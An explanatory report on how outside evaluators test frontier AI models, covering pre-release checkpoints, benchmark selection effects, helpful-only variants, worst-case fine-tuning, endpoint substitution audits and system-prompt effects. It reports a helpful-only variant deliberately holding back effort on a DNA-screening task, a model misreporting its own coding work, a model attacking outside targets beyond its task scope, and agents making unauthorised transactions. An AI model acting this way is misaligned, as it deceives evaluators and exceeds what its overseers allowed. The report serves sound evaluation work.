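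OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. Unlike the preview, it could process images. OpenAI had also tuned it for chat and other products and given it less computing power for each answer. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles but had not directly trained the released model on the benchmark. Each of these differences could have affected the score, and ARC Prize had no version that isolated any of them. The label "low" also changed meaning, from six attempts in December to a reasoning setting in April, so no two published scores differ only in the weights.

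Missing answers explain little of the drop. At medium effort, o3 answered 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Even if o3 had solved all seven, it would have scored only 60%. At high effort, it answered only 37 puzzles, with 82% accuracy, which looks close to the preview's performance. ARC Prize left the high-effort result off the leaderboard because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles.

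The gap on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is harder to interpret. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, compared OpenAI's December claim of 25% with the roughly 10% that Epoch AI measured after the release. Epoch AI did not accuse OpenAI of misreporting. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems, since one version of the benchmark had 180 problems and the other 290. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released model more for speed and everyday use.

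OpenAI's December announcement gave two FrontierMath scores for o3, one of at least 25% and one of no more than about 10%. The lower score is close to what Epoch AI later measured, so the settings could account for much of the difference. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revision of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Neither of the old o3 scores is directly comparable with scores on the new version.

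### Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick

OpenAI changed o3 after an outside test. In April 2025, Meta submitted one version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena's public ranking and released a different one. LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of direct comparisons.

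Maverick took second place on LMArena with a rating of 1417. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) describes how researchers who read Meta's documentation then noticed that the company had submitted an "experimental chat version" "optimized for conversationality". The model that developers could download was different. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. The two versions probably differed less in quality than in rank, since many models on the list had similar ratings.

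In a statement reproduced by the independent researcher Willison (2025), LMArena responded that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and promised to update its own rules. Meta had partly disclosed the customisation in its launch announcement, which Willison also quoted, by attributing the 1417 rating to "an experimental chat version". But most people would remember only that Maverick came second, and they could not use the version that had ranked there. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with all types of custom variants.

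LMArena let some companies test several variants at once and publish only the score they preferred. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected a sample of LMArena's comparisons and identified 27 private Meta models on the main ranking shortly before the Llama 4 release. Google had 10 in the period they studied. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google, but they disclosed this and ran their own tests of the effect of selecting scores.

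Singh and colleagues began by submitting the same checkpoint twice under different names. The copies were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each rating was uncertain by about 20 points in either direction, so a gap of this size is unsurprising. A company that published only the higher rating would still have gained places through luck. The researchers then submitted two different candidates for the final version of another model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

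The reason is mathematical. A measured rating is the model's true rating plus a random error. If a company tests several variants and publishes the highest result, it tends to select a variant whose error was positive. For N variants,

expected value of the highest measured rating > expected value of a typical measured rating,

as long as N is at least 2 and the ratings vary. Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and that the uncertainty of 20 points is a 95% interval, which makes the standard deviation of the error about 10 points. The best of the 27 will then come out about 20 points too high on average. Real variants also differ in quality, which gives the company more to choose from. Singh and colleagues did not have the ratings of Meta's private variants, so nobody outside can calculate how much Meta gained in this way.

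Selection can also distort safety tests, in the opposite direction. If ten checkpoints each misbehave in 2% of runs and a developer tests each one 100 times, there is about a 76% chance that at least one will show no misbehaviour. If the developer releases that checkpoint and reports its result, the result comes from a genuine test of the released model, but the model's true rate is still 2%. Measuring the rate again using only new runs on the chosen checkpoint would remove the bias.

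### How testers can deal with an unfinished model

The simplest solution is for evaluators to ask for the final checkpoint, even if only for the last few days. They can build and debug their tests on an early version and save the final one for the tests that most depend on it. UK AISI tested Mythos 5's cyber capabilities on early checkpoints but received the final launch version of the cyber safeguards to attack.

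If the final checkpoint isn't available, evaluators can ask what the developer has changed or still plans to change. Their questions would ideally cover each step in the table above, including which kinds of task the later reinforcement learning rewarded, whether the developer merged checkpoints, and at what numerical precision the released model will run. Asking only whether the checkpoint is nearly final is too vague to be useful. The o3 case suggests also asking how much computing power the public version will be able to use per answer, and whether training included any of the benchmark's tasks. The Maverick case suggests asking how many variants the developer tested and how it chose among them.

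The developer's answers are more useful in a written statement, because the evaluator can quote it and others can hold the developer to it. The statement should identify both checkpoints, list the changes between them and give both checkpoints' scores on the same internal tests. Without those scores, readers have only the developer's expectation that the versions are similar, as with Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot. Even with scores, an evaluator usually cannot verify the statement, and two checkpoints that do equally well on one test may differ on another.

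Evaluators can get stronger evidence by keeping their access long enough to repeat part of the test on the final version. UK AISI did this with Mythos Preview, and its second results changed the conclusion about "Cooling Tower". For a claim that the model cannot do something, the best tasks to repeat are those the early checkpoint nearly completed, because a modest improvement would show up there first. "Doing Life" would have been a good choice for Mythos 5, which had come within two steps of finishing it. For a claim about tendencies, evaluators can repeat the scenarios that produced bad behaviour, along with some that did not, in case later training created a new problem. The number of runs they need depends on how small a change they want to detect.

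Evaluators should test the early and final checkpoints on the same tasks under the same conditions, ideally at the same time. Otherwise a change in the test can look like a change in the model. Anthropic discovered that its test of training speed had run on whichever type of processor was available. When it repeated the test on fixed hardware, Claude Opus 4.7's average speed-up rose from 35 times to 51 times. An evaluator who compared a new checkpoint's result with the old published figure could have mistaken the effect of better hardware for a large gain in ability.

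## Testing a version without refusal training

Developers also make model versions they never intend to release. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities most often ask for the helpful-only variant, which follows instructions that the released model would refuse.

A filter can block a request to a released model, or the model can refuse it because of its training. Switching off the filters doesn't change the weights, so the model can still refuse. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had switched off the biology filters, and no filter blocked anything. The model still wholly or partly refused 23% of attempts at one task, designing DNA fragments that get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. A version without refusal training, called a helpful-only variant, has different weights, so its scores are for a different checkpoint from the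 released one.

### How developers make one

One way to produce a version without refusal training is to leave out harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse. Ko, Yang and colleagues did roughly this in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models* (2025), using public training examples and a filter for refusals. This is harder for a frontier developer because safety training is no longer a separate final step. OpenAI describes alignment work on Astra that ran from choosing pre-training data to grading during reinforcement learning. A variant that skipped every stage with some safety content would also miss much of the training that makes the model capable.

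The other way is to train the refusals away afterwards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. They added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%. After they adjusted the training settings, the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Anthropic also describes variants with the harmlessness safeguards "trained away", which suggests the same method.

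Neither method of removing refusals restores knowledge that the model never acquired. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data by about half, but the cut seems to have made little difference. Wallace and colleagues also removed the refusals from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the cut, and the two models did about equally well on biology.

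### What OpenAI means by "railfree"

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that SecureBio tested a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't define the word. The clearest definition is in a footnote to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which says that railfree models, also known as helpful-only models, have the system-level guardrails switched off and show no learned refusals. METR also received a railfree version of Sol, along with the final checkpoint. OpenAI later described a checkpoint of Astra as "bio-railfree (helpful-only)", which fits SecureBio's definition.

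The prefix "bio-" may mean that OpenAI removed only the refusals about biology, in which case the same checkpoint might still refuse to write an exploit. OpenAI's public documents do not make this clear. Evaluators who receive a railfree model can ask which subjects the removal covers and check by sending requests that the ordinary model refuses.

### Refusals scored as inability

Evaluators want a helpful-only variant because benchmarks normally count a refusal as a wrong answer. On one biology test with long written answers, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals and gave the model extra training in biology, the model outscored the human experts.

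Partial refusal is harder to spot. In an invented example, a model is able to do 70 of 100 tasks but refuses half of them, chosen at random. It attempts 50 tasks and succeeds at 70% of those, which is 35. Its score is

ability × (1 − refusal rate) = 0.70 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.35, or 35%.

An evaluator who leaves out the refused tasks gets the correct score, 35 out of 50, or 70%, but only because the refusals are random. Real models refuse the requests that look most dangerous, which may be harder or easier than the rest. If they are harder, leaving them out makes the score too high, as with the blocked questions in Ana's test.

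If the evaluator doesn't know how the model would have done on the refused tasks, the results give only a range. The lower end counts every refusal as a failure, and the upper end counts them all as successes. In the example with random refusals, the range is 35% to 85%.

OpenAI published both ends of this range for Astra on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Each test has a warning threshold based on human experts' performance.

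| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes | Warning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The refusals don't change the conclusion on three of the tests, because both ends of the range are on the same side of the line. On the test of hands-on knowledge, the range includes the line, so the scores can't show whether Astra would cross it. A helpful-only variant that answered every question would have given a single score rather than a range.

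Refusals can also make a new model look more dangerous than an old one if they are scored differently for each. On the same test of hands-on knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 65% with refusals counted as failures and 83.8% with refusals counted as successes. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the same family as Sol, scored 84.1% with refusals counted as successes. Comparing Terra's 84.1% with GPT-5.4's 65% would suggest a large gain in dangerous knowledge, but the two models did about equally well when refusals counted as successes for both.

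SecureBio often leaves refused questions out of its scores, which can favour models that refuse a lot. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 64.7% on a test about especially dangerous human pathogens and refused almost nothing. Only GPT-5.4, which refused 35% of the test, and Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 90%, scored higher. The Opus 4 score is therefore based on less than a tenth of the questions. SecureBio marks such results in its charts.

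Evaluators can't always tell what counts as a refusal. In every run of one protein-design task, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint said it would not help. It then often researched an "alternative" workflow that earned points by meeting many of the original task's criteria. SecureBio would have missed this help if it had relied on the refusal statements alone. Evaluators can avoid most of these judgements by testing a helpful-only variant.

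Without a version that lacks refusal training, evaluators sometimes have nothing to measure. The launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol refused the DNA-screening task outright, even though OpenAI had switched off the filters. The railfree version set a new record on the task by reliably finding a known but inconvenient way around a commercial screening program. Evaluators who can't get a helpful-only variant can try jailbreaks, or ask repeatedly and keep only the answers that aren't refusals. Wallace and colleagues did both with other companies' models. However, a jailbreak may make the answers worse, and asking repeatedly doesn't help if the model always refuses.

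### Whether the helpful-only score is an upper bound

The helpful-only score is an upper bound on what the released product can do if the helpful-only variant has all the abilities of the released weights, applies them as fully, and has at least as good tools and as much computing power. Any of these conditions can fail, so the product could do better than the variant, even though it seems to have the same abilities with obstacles added.

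Removing the refusals may change the model's abilities. OpenAI ran both the ordinary Astra and a helpful-only variant on four tests related to biological design:

| Test | Ordinary model | Helpful-only variant | Warning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of mutations on a protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Mutations in an evolving virus of bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
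| Which of five proteins binds to a target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30% |

The variant did better on two tests and worse on one, and both versions did equally badly on the last. Chance could explain the small gaps, and every score is well below its warning threshold, so the choice of version did not affect OpenAI's conclusion. The choice could matter for a model that scores closer to a threshold.

Evaluators can look for this problem by running both versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, which neither version refuses. If the variant does clearly worse, the extra training has probably damaged it, and its scores on dangerous tasks are probably too low. The GPQA comparison for gpt-oss was this kind of check.

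The variant may also come from an earlier point in training than the final model. SecureBio received a railfree version of the checkpoint that OpenAI described as Sol's representative launch candidate, so its results for the two versions are fairly comparable. Anthropic's helpful-only variant of Claude Mythos 5 was the earlier snapshot that Anthropic had not directly compared with the final model, so the variant's scores could be too low even if removing the refusals did not reduce its capabilities.

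Finally, a variant may hold back. Anthropic found signs of this in Mythos 5.

### How hard the Mythos 5 variant tried

Besides the expert red-teaming, Anthropic used the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for automated tests on tasks related to known biological weapons and for uplift trials, which studied how much the model helped people plan an attack. Anthropic also sampled 2,440 transcripts from its automated tests to find out whether its models had held back. The helpful-only version had produced 1,700 of them, all on the biological weapons tasks. The rest came from tests of AI research and computer security.

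Claude Mythos Preview graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate errors or low effort, and separately for anything else of concern. A researcher then read the nine transcripts that scored above 1 on the first scale or above 3 on the second. In six, the helpful-only variant considered refusing but decided to do the task properly. In two, it was designing DNA fragments to get past screening, and its reasoning included a plan not to try too hard because the result could be harmful. The ninth was about whether to cheat on a speed test.

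Anthropic acknowledged that this behaviour was unintended and added some uncertainty to its conclusions, but thought that it probably had no significant effect. It gave three reasons:

- The variant's doubts did not seem to lead to refusals or noticeably worse work. In the two DNA cases, its answers made a trade-off that models also make when they are simply trying to complete the task.
- The variant usually pointed out the weaknesses in its own work, so the experts would probably have noticed any reluctance and found a way past it.
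- Several of the most important tests involved tasks that were not especially harmful, so the model had little reason to hold back.

The numbers partly support Anthropic. Eight transcripts out of 1,700 is about 0.5%, so even if the variant had failed all eight tasks because of its doubts, the average score would hardly have changed. But both cases of reduced effort came from the DNA-screening task, so the rate on that task was higher than the sample average. The grader could also find only reluctance that showed in the transcript. And the sample did not include the sessions with human experts, for which Anthropic relied on its second reason.

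An underestimate of the model's abilities would matter more for some conclusions than for others. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so a score that was too low would not change that decision. It would matter more for new kinds of weapons, where Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of its threshold but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. That conclusion rested partly on expert sessions and an uplift trial with the helpful-only variant. Anthropic's third reason partly addresses this concern, because it ran its automated tests for new weapons on the final model, and those tests tend not to provoke refusals.

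The variant's awareness of being tested may have had the opposite effect. In one transcript, it gave the task's resemblance to an evaluation as one reason for helping, so it might have helped less readily with a request that looked real.

A helpful-only score is therefore a good estimate of what the weights can do, but it isn't a guaranteed maximum. Evaluators can also test the ordinary model and require scores to fall below the threshold by some margin before they conclude that a model is safe.

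### What the variant shows about the released model's behaviour

Evaluators can learn little about the released model's propensities from a helpful-only variant, because the developer has deliberately changed some of them. If the variant agrees to plan a crime, that reflects how the developer trained it, and the released model might refuse every time. For this reason, Anthropic left out its measures of cooperation with misuse when it compared the two versions of Mythos 5.

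Removing refusals can also affect behaviour the developer did not mean to change. A model trained to comply with every request may become less likely to question a doubtful instruction or ask for permission, or it may keep its old views but stop acting on them. The Mythos 5 variant often stated that an AI should not cooperate with misuse, and then cooperated. An evaluator who studied only the variant might conclude that Mythos 5 routinely acts against its stated values, when the mismatch seems to come from removing the refusals.

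Evaluators learn more from the variant when they run the same test on both versions. In Anthropic's comparison, a third model investigated each version about 1,450 times, looking for bad behaviour in many scenarios. The final model very rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative, and this was largely true of the variant too. This suggests that the low rate does not depend on the training that makes Mythos 5 refuse. The investigations allowed no more than 50 actions each and gave the models no working computer environment, so the results are weaker evidence about long agent tasks.

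Such a comparison also helps evaluators interpret capability tests. If the variant had hidden goals, it might do badly on purpose, which would make its scores less reliable. Anthropic ran the comparison partly to look for such goals.

Sometimes the variant's own behaviour matters. Someone who stole a model's weights could remove the refusals and would then have something like the helpful-only version. Developers also use these variants in their own work. For example, a helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 4.8 investigated both versions of Mythos 5. To find out whether such a variant is safe to use inside a company, evaluators need to test the variant itself.

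### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case

Even a perfect helpful-only variant shows only what a model can do after its existing training, but an attacker who has the weights can train the model further. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous such an attacker could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

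They started from a near-final checkpoint of the larger gpt-oss model and used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods. For biology, they trained the model to comply with harmful requests, to search the web while it reasoned, and to answer questions from a collection of specialist datasets. In early experiments, it lagged furthest behind human experts in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For computer security, they trained it on high-school and university-level hacking puzzles and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

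The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. Even with the extra training, it did worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols. Wallace and colleagues also had several copies of the model vote on each answer, but this brought no further improvement.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests, but did worse on the others and in computer security overall. On four of SecureBio's tests, it was about as good as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

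Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those. This makes gpt-oss seem to add more to the existing danger than it did, which is the safer error when deciding on a release. The result also depends on how well OpenAI trained the model, which is a more serious limitation. Better data or methods might have raised the scores further. OpenAI's methods were probably better than those of most attackers in 2025, but released weights stay available while attackers' methods improve.

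A helpful-only variant and a fine-tuned model thus give different upper estimates of what attackers could get from a model. The helpful-only variant better indicates what someone might get from a closed model with a successful jailbreak, and Wallace and colleagues used the helpful-only o3 for roughly that purpose. The fine-tuned model is relevant when attackers can train the model themselves, as anyone with the means can once the weights are public. Its results may greatly overstate the risk from a model that people can reach only through an ordinary endpoint.

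Few outside evaluators could afford the computing power for this kind of training. The gpt-oss study shows one way for a developer and an evaluator to divide the work. OpenAI trained the model for the worst case, then partnered with SecureBio to run SecureBio's tests on it.

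## Checking the version, system prompt and settings behind an endpoint

Evaluators have to check that the endpoint serves the version the developer agreed to supply, and find out what else affects the answers. The version comes first, because results about a prompt or a setting mean little if the model changes partway through the test. The system prompt, the task instructions, and settings such as reasoning effort come next.

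### Names and versions

Developers commonly offer two kinds of model name. One kind follows the latest release, so a hypothetical "model-m-latest" might refer to one checkpoint in June and another in July. The other kind contains a date or version number, such as "model-m-2026-06-09", and should refer to the same checkpoint until the developer retires it. An evaluator who uses the first kind in a test lasting several weeks may unknowingly average the scores of two models. Using the second kind avoids this. It also helps to save the model name returned with each answer, in case it differs from the one requested.

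The software around a model's weights can change even if its dated name doesn't. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and revised it two days later because it had changed a safeguard that looks for attempts to build frontier language models. Under the revised safeguard, a flagged request can fall back to an Opus model. An evaluator who sent the same requests before and after the change could have got different results even if the name and weights stayed the same.

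Before a release, the model name may be only a private code word, and the developer can switch it to a newer checkpoint at any time. Evaluators can ask the developer to promise in writing not to change the checkpoint during the test, or at least to tell them about every change.

### Faults and differences in serving

Two servers can run the same weights and still give different answers, because chips and serving software differ in how they round numbers and in what order they add them. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which changing only the serving software changed a model's output.

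Faults can do more damage. Three of them lowered the quality of Anthropic's models in August and September 2025. InfoQ (2025) summarised the company's account:

| Fault | Models and dates |
|---|---|
| A routing error related to context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once | 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| A wrong configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips, which corrupted some output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September |
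| A compiler bug on TPU chips, in the step that finds the most likely next tokens | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

Anthropic serves Claude on several kinds of chip, and each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made users' complaints hard to interpret. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still adding to the list of affected models on 12 September and closed the incident five days later. Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). Evaluators have reason to take the problem seriously even if they don't suspect a provider of lowering quality to save resources, because these faults lowered it by accident.

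Agent tests are especially exposed to such faults because each run makes many requests. If the routing error had hit requests independently, an agent that sent Sonnet 4 ten requests in the worst hour would have had an 83% chance of at least one going to the wrong server (1 − 0.84^10 ≈ 0.83). On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, which also sells access to Claude, the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. Two evaluators could therefore have tested the same model in the same week through different hosts, with only one encountering the error.

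Evaluators can limit the effect of endpoint faults on their results by spreading their runs over several days and saving the time, host and any server identifier for each request. If the developer later announces a fault, evaluators can use these records to find the affected runs and repeat them.

### A statistical test for whether two endpoints match

Evaluators can also check an endpoint themselves. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical comparison that needs only the text of the answers. It focuses mainly on companies that host models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama. A host can save money by compressing the weights, and few of its customers would notice.

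The test has four steps:

1. Choose some prompts and collect answers from two places. One is the endpoint. The other is a reference, such as the public weights on the evaluator's own computer or the same endpoint at an earlier date. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and collected about 10 continuations of each from both places.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same character. This gives a rough measure of similarity.
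3. Average the similarity within the reference answers, within the endpoint's answers, and between the two groups. Then calculate

   distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the endpoint − 2 × similarity between them.

If both groups of answers come from the same model under the same conditions, the distance between them should be close to zero. The evaluator shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the test flags the endpoint.

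To see why the formula works, suppose the reference model answers a prompt with "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, and two answers count as similar only if they are identical. Two reference answers then match with probability 0.5. If the endpoint answers "red" 90% of the time and "blue" otherwise, two of its answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. It would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 if the endpoint had the same distribution as the reference. An evaluator who looked only at the most common answer might miss this change.

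In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected compressed and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. (A watermarked model favours certain words so that software can later recognise its text.) The test was much less likely to detect a difference only in numerical precision, such as 32-bit versus 16-bit numbers. It usually detected even brief fine-tuning. It also detected every swap between different models except some within the Llama family, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

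Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published, even though the test accepted either of two common levels of precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One host's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The researchers disclosed that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and they did not share the results with any host before publication.

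A flagged endpoint may still get the same benchmark score. On a set of programming problems, the measured distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between endpoints. The test therefore gives evaluators a reason to investigate, but they can't use the distance to correct a score.

### Newer tests for substituted models

The 2024 test compares everything about the answers, so it also reacts to differences that don't come from a model substitution. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tried it on endpoints that served the right model with various system prompts, temperatures and added documents. The test caught all 60 substitutions, but it also raised a false alarm in 29 of the 30 trials with the right model.

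Their own method asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The auditor has the developer's official endpoint propose obscure facts with numerical answers, then keeps the questions that it answers the same way every time. A stable wrong answer is as useful as a right one, because other models are less likely to make the same mistake. The auditor next repeats the questions to see how often the official endpoint contradicts its earlier answers, and takes a cautious upper estimate of that rate, p₀. Finally, the auditor puts the n questions to the suspect endpoint and counts k mismatches. The endpoint fails if

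P(X ≥ k) < 0.05, where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀.

An endpoint fails the test if the real model would rarely produce as many mismatches. For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers kept 681 questions, and the official endpoint gave inconsistent answers to 4.3% of them. One reseller's supposed Opus 4.6 gave a different answer 47.9% of the time.

The method caught all 155 substitutions in which a model of the same price class or a cheaper one replaced the advertised model, and it raised no false alarms in 16 control trials. It also made no mistakes in the trials with changed prompts and temperatures. In September 2026, Fang and colleagues repeated the control trials with newer models and had no false alarms in 28 trials. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the work of preparing the questions. Fang and colleagues also checked 28 endpoints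 from six resellers. Seven failed, and six of those claimed to serve Claude models. A failure shows only that the answers don't match, so finding the cause requires further investigation.

A host may also replace the model for only some requests. Fang and colleagues estimated that two rounds of their audit would catch a cheap substitute 95% of the time once it handled somewhere between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the models. Mei and colleagues aimed at smaller shares. Their method runs the claimed model's weights over each answer and measures how surprising the text is to that model:

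z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

A different temperature or repetition penalty tends to shift all the answers together, so the method first adjusts the temperature in its own calculation until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still have a z above 3, because a substitute model leaves some answers that remain surprising at any temperature. With 200 requests, when 10% of the answers were substituted, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request types. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints.

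In one of the 16 combinations, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by the developer and giving long answers. The method caught this substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older release answered a quarter of the requests. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, which outside evaluators have only for open-weight models.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, used the 2024 test on eight model configurations from three resellers. It cautions that a pass does not certify an honest service, because the test covers only the samples collected. A dishonest host could also recognise the auditor's questions and send those to the real model.

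Most pre-release tests run on the developer's own servers. The developer is less likely to swap the model there to save money, but outsiders have no reference to compare the endpoint with. An evaluator can still detect changes by collecting a sample on the first day and repeating it every few days with the same prompts and settings. The 2024 test suits this purpose because it reacts to almost any difference. Fang and colleagues' method can then help determine whether the model itself has changed or only its prompt or temperature. Neither method can confirm that the endpoint served the promised checkpoint on the first day, so the evaluator relies on the developer's statement for that.

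### Finding and testing the system prompt

Some hosts add their own system prompt even on a bare programming interface. One host does this openly, and Mei and colleagues' test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although it may well have been serving the right model. Evaluators can ask for the exact text and check the number of input tokens, which many interfaces report. If a five-word request is counted as 800 tokens, someone has added text. A normal count doesn't rule out hidden text, since a host may not count its own additions.

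The best way to measure a prompt's effect is to run the same tasks with and without it and keep everything else fixed. OpenAI's test of its agents' confirmation policy worked this way. The table gives the rates of unwanted outcomes without the policy and then with it:

| Model | All unwanted outcomes | Unauthorised transactions | Data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% → 7.2% | 33.5% → 5.3% | 15.4% → 8.5% |
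| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% → 5.7% | 24.6% → 4.6% | 9.6% → 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% → 8.0% | 38.0% → 7.4% | 14.1% → 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% → 3.0% | 6.8% → 4.3% | 4.3% → 4.5% |

The prompt changes how the models compare. Sol made unauthorised transactions 5.6 times as often as Astra without the policy, and 1.7 times as often with it. An evaluator who tested only the bare models would correctly find that Astra makes far fewer unauthorised transactions by itself, but would overstate how much safer users become by switching from Sol to Astra, because users get the policy by default. The policy also helped much more with some problems than others, cutting Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths but its data leaks by just over a third.

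Some published results come from tests that deliberately omit the product's prompt. OpenAI tested how often its models misreport their own work in coding tasks. It left out the standard instructions that its products include to prevent this. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra. The comparison shows what training achieved, but the rates in OpenAI's products may differ.

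Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 found that some responses about suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models, and that child safety also needed work. Anthropic updated the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, and reported that this largely dealt with the problems. Companies that build applications on the API don't automatically get those instructions. An evaluator who tests only claude.ai could therefore miss a weakness that remains in the model's weights, while testing only the API could lead an evaluator to report a problem that claude.ai users seldom encounter.

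Responses from the chat service and the programming interface may differ for reasons other than the system prompt. Anthropic's apps, for example, automatically reroute flagged Fable 5 requests to an Opus model, while the programming interface doesn't by default. If the developer discloses the chat service's system prompt, evaluators can isolate its effect by comparing responses through the programming interface with and without it.

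### Grok's instructions in July 2025

A change of instructions can alter a product's behavior overnight. In July 2025, Grok, the xAI chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, said that a software update late on 7 July had accidentally restored outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before Grok went offline temporarily.

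xAI looked for the cause with ablations, experiments that remove or change one part at a time. Its statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, blamed three passages. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The last two look harmless, and an evaluator who had only read them might not have predicted the result. Running the model with the full text would have been a better check.

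Grok's behaviour on 8 July could have had several causes. xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too. A different model might have handled the same instructions better. But if xAI's account is right, an evaluator with access to the weights alone could not have foreseen what Grok would do that day. The old instructions also came from a separate piece of code, so evaluators who receive a system prompt need to ask whether the server sends anything else.

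### Task instructions and the limits they set

The evaluator controls the task instructions, but their wording can still greatly change a result, as in UK AISI's simulated security exercises with Astra. The tasks were difficult, and earlier attempts had supposedly failed. Other AI models simulated the results of every action, so Astra could not reach a real network.

Astra attacked outside targets in 12.0% of about 500 runs (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 15%) when the description of the task's scope did not mention the internet. The rate fell to 0.4% (roughly 0.05% to 1.4%) when the description ruled out internet access more explicitly. The difference is too large to attribute to chance.

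OpenAI's summary of the test quotes neither version, so readers can't tell how strong the ban in the second one was. "More explicitly" might mean one short sentence or several firm warnings. Other evaluators would need the exact text to repeat the comparison.

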